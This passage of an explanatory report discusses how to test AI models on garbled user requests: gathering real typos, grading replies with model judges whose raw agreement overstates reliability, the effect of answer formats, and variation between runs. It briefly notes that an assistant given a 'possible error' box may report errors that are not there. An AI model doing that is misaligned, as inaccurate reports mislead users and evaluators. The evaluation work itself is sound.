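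Collections of real errors have gaps too. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) gathered more than 40,000 typos from corrections to Wikipedia articles, but few involve names. Such a collection also contains only errors that an editor noticed, so it would miss "Dana" typed instead of "Dan", because both are real names.

A developer could collect real errors by showing people pictures of completed order forms and having them type or speak the requests. The form shows what each person was supposed to request. This method is expensive because, if 5% of requests go wrong, collecting 500 garbled ones takes 10,000 requests. Paid participants may also type more carefully than someone in a hurry. A practical test could use artificial errors for the matched sets and a smaller collection of real errors to check whether the results hold.

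### Grading the replies

Software can check much of this test without a model judge, because the order form shows whether the assistant chose chairs, charts or fish. A judge is mainly useful for deciding whether the assistant told the user about a change and whether any question it asked was relevant.

Even for those decisions, high agreement with people can be misleading. Suppose 90% of replies mention no change. A judge that always answers "no change mentioned" will agree with a careful human reader 90% of the time, but it will miss every reply that does mention a change. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero for this judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluated 21 model judges on about 541,000 judgments. On one widely used test set, simple agreement was 33–41 points higher than kappa. Two judges gave the same verdict more than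 95% of the time on repeated runs but were strongly biased by the order of the answers.

Several judges are not necessarily better than one, because they may make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures how much judges' errors overlap, as well as how accurate each judge is. A judge can also be better in one language than in another. *Pushback in a Haystack* had a model label objections in replies and measured its agreement with human readers. In English, the model's kappa with the readers was 0.78, close to the 0.82 between two people. In Yoruba it was 0.67, compared with 0.89 between people.

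The answer format can change the behavior being tested. Yang and Wang repeated their experiment with four models, replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and having the models name the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the solvable ones. An assistant that has to fill in a box marked "possible error" may likewise report more errors than it would in conversation, including some that aren't there, so the test should let it reply as it would to a user.

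Finally, the developer should run every request several times. Yang and Wang found that Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a later run. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) gave five smaller models the same questions twice, and 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong. That is well above the 2% rate of false repairs in the example, so a developer who compared one clean run with one garbled run could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the wording.
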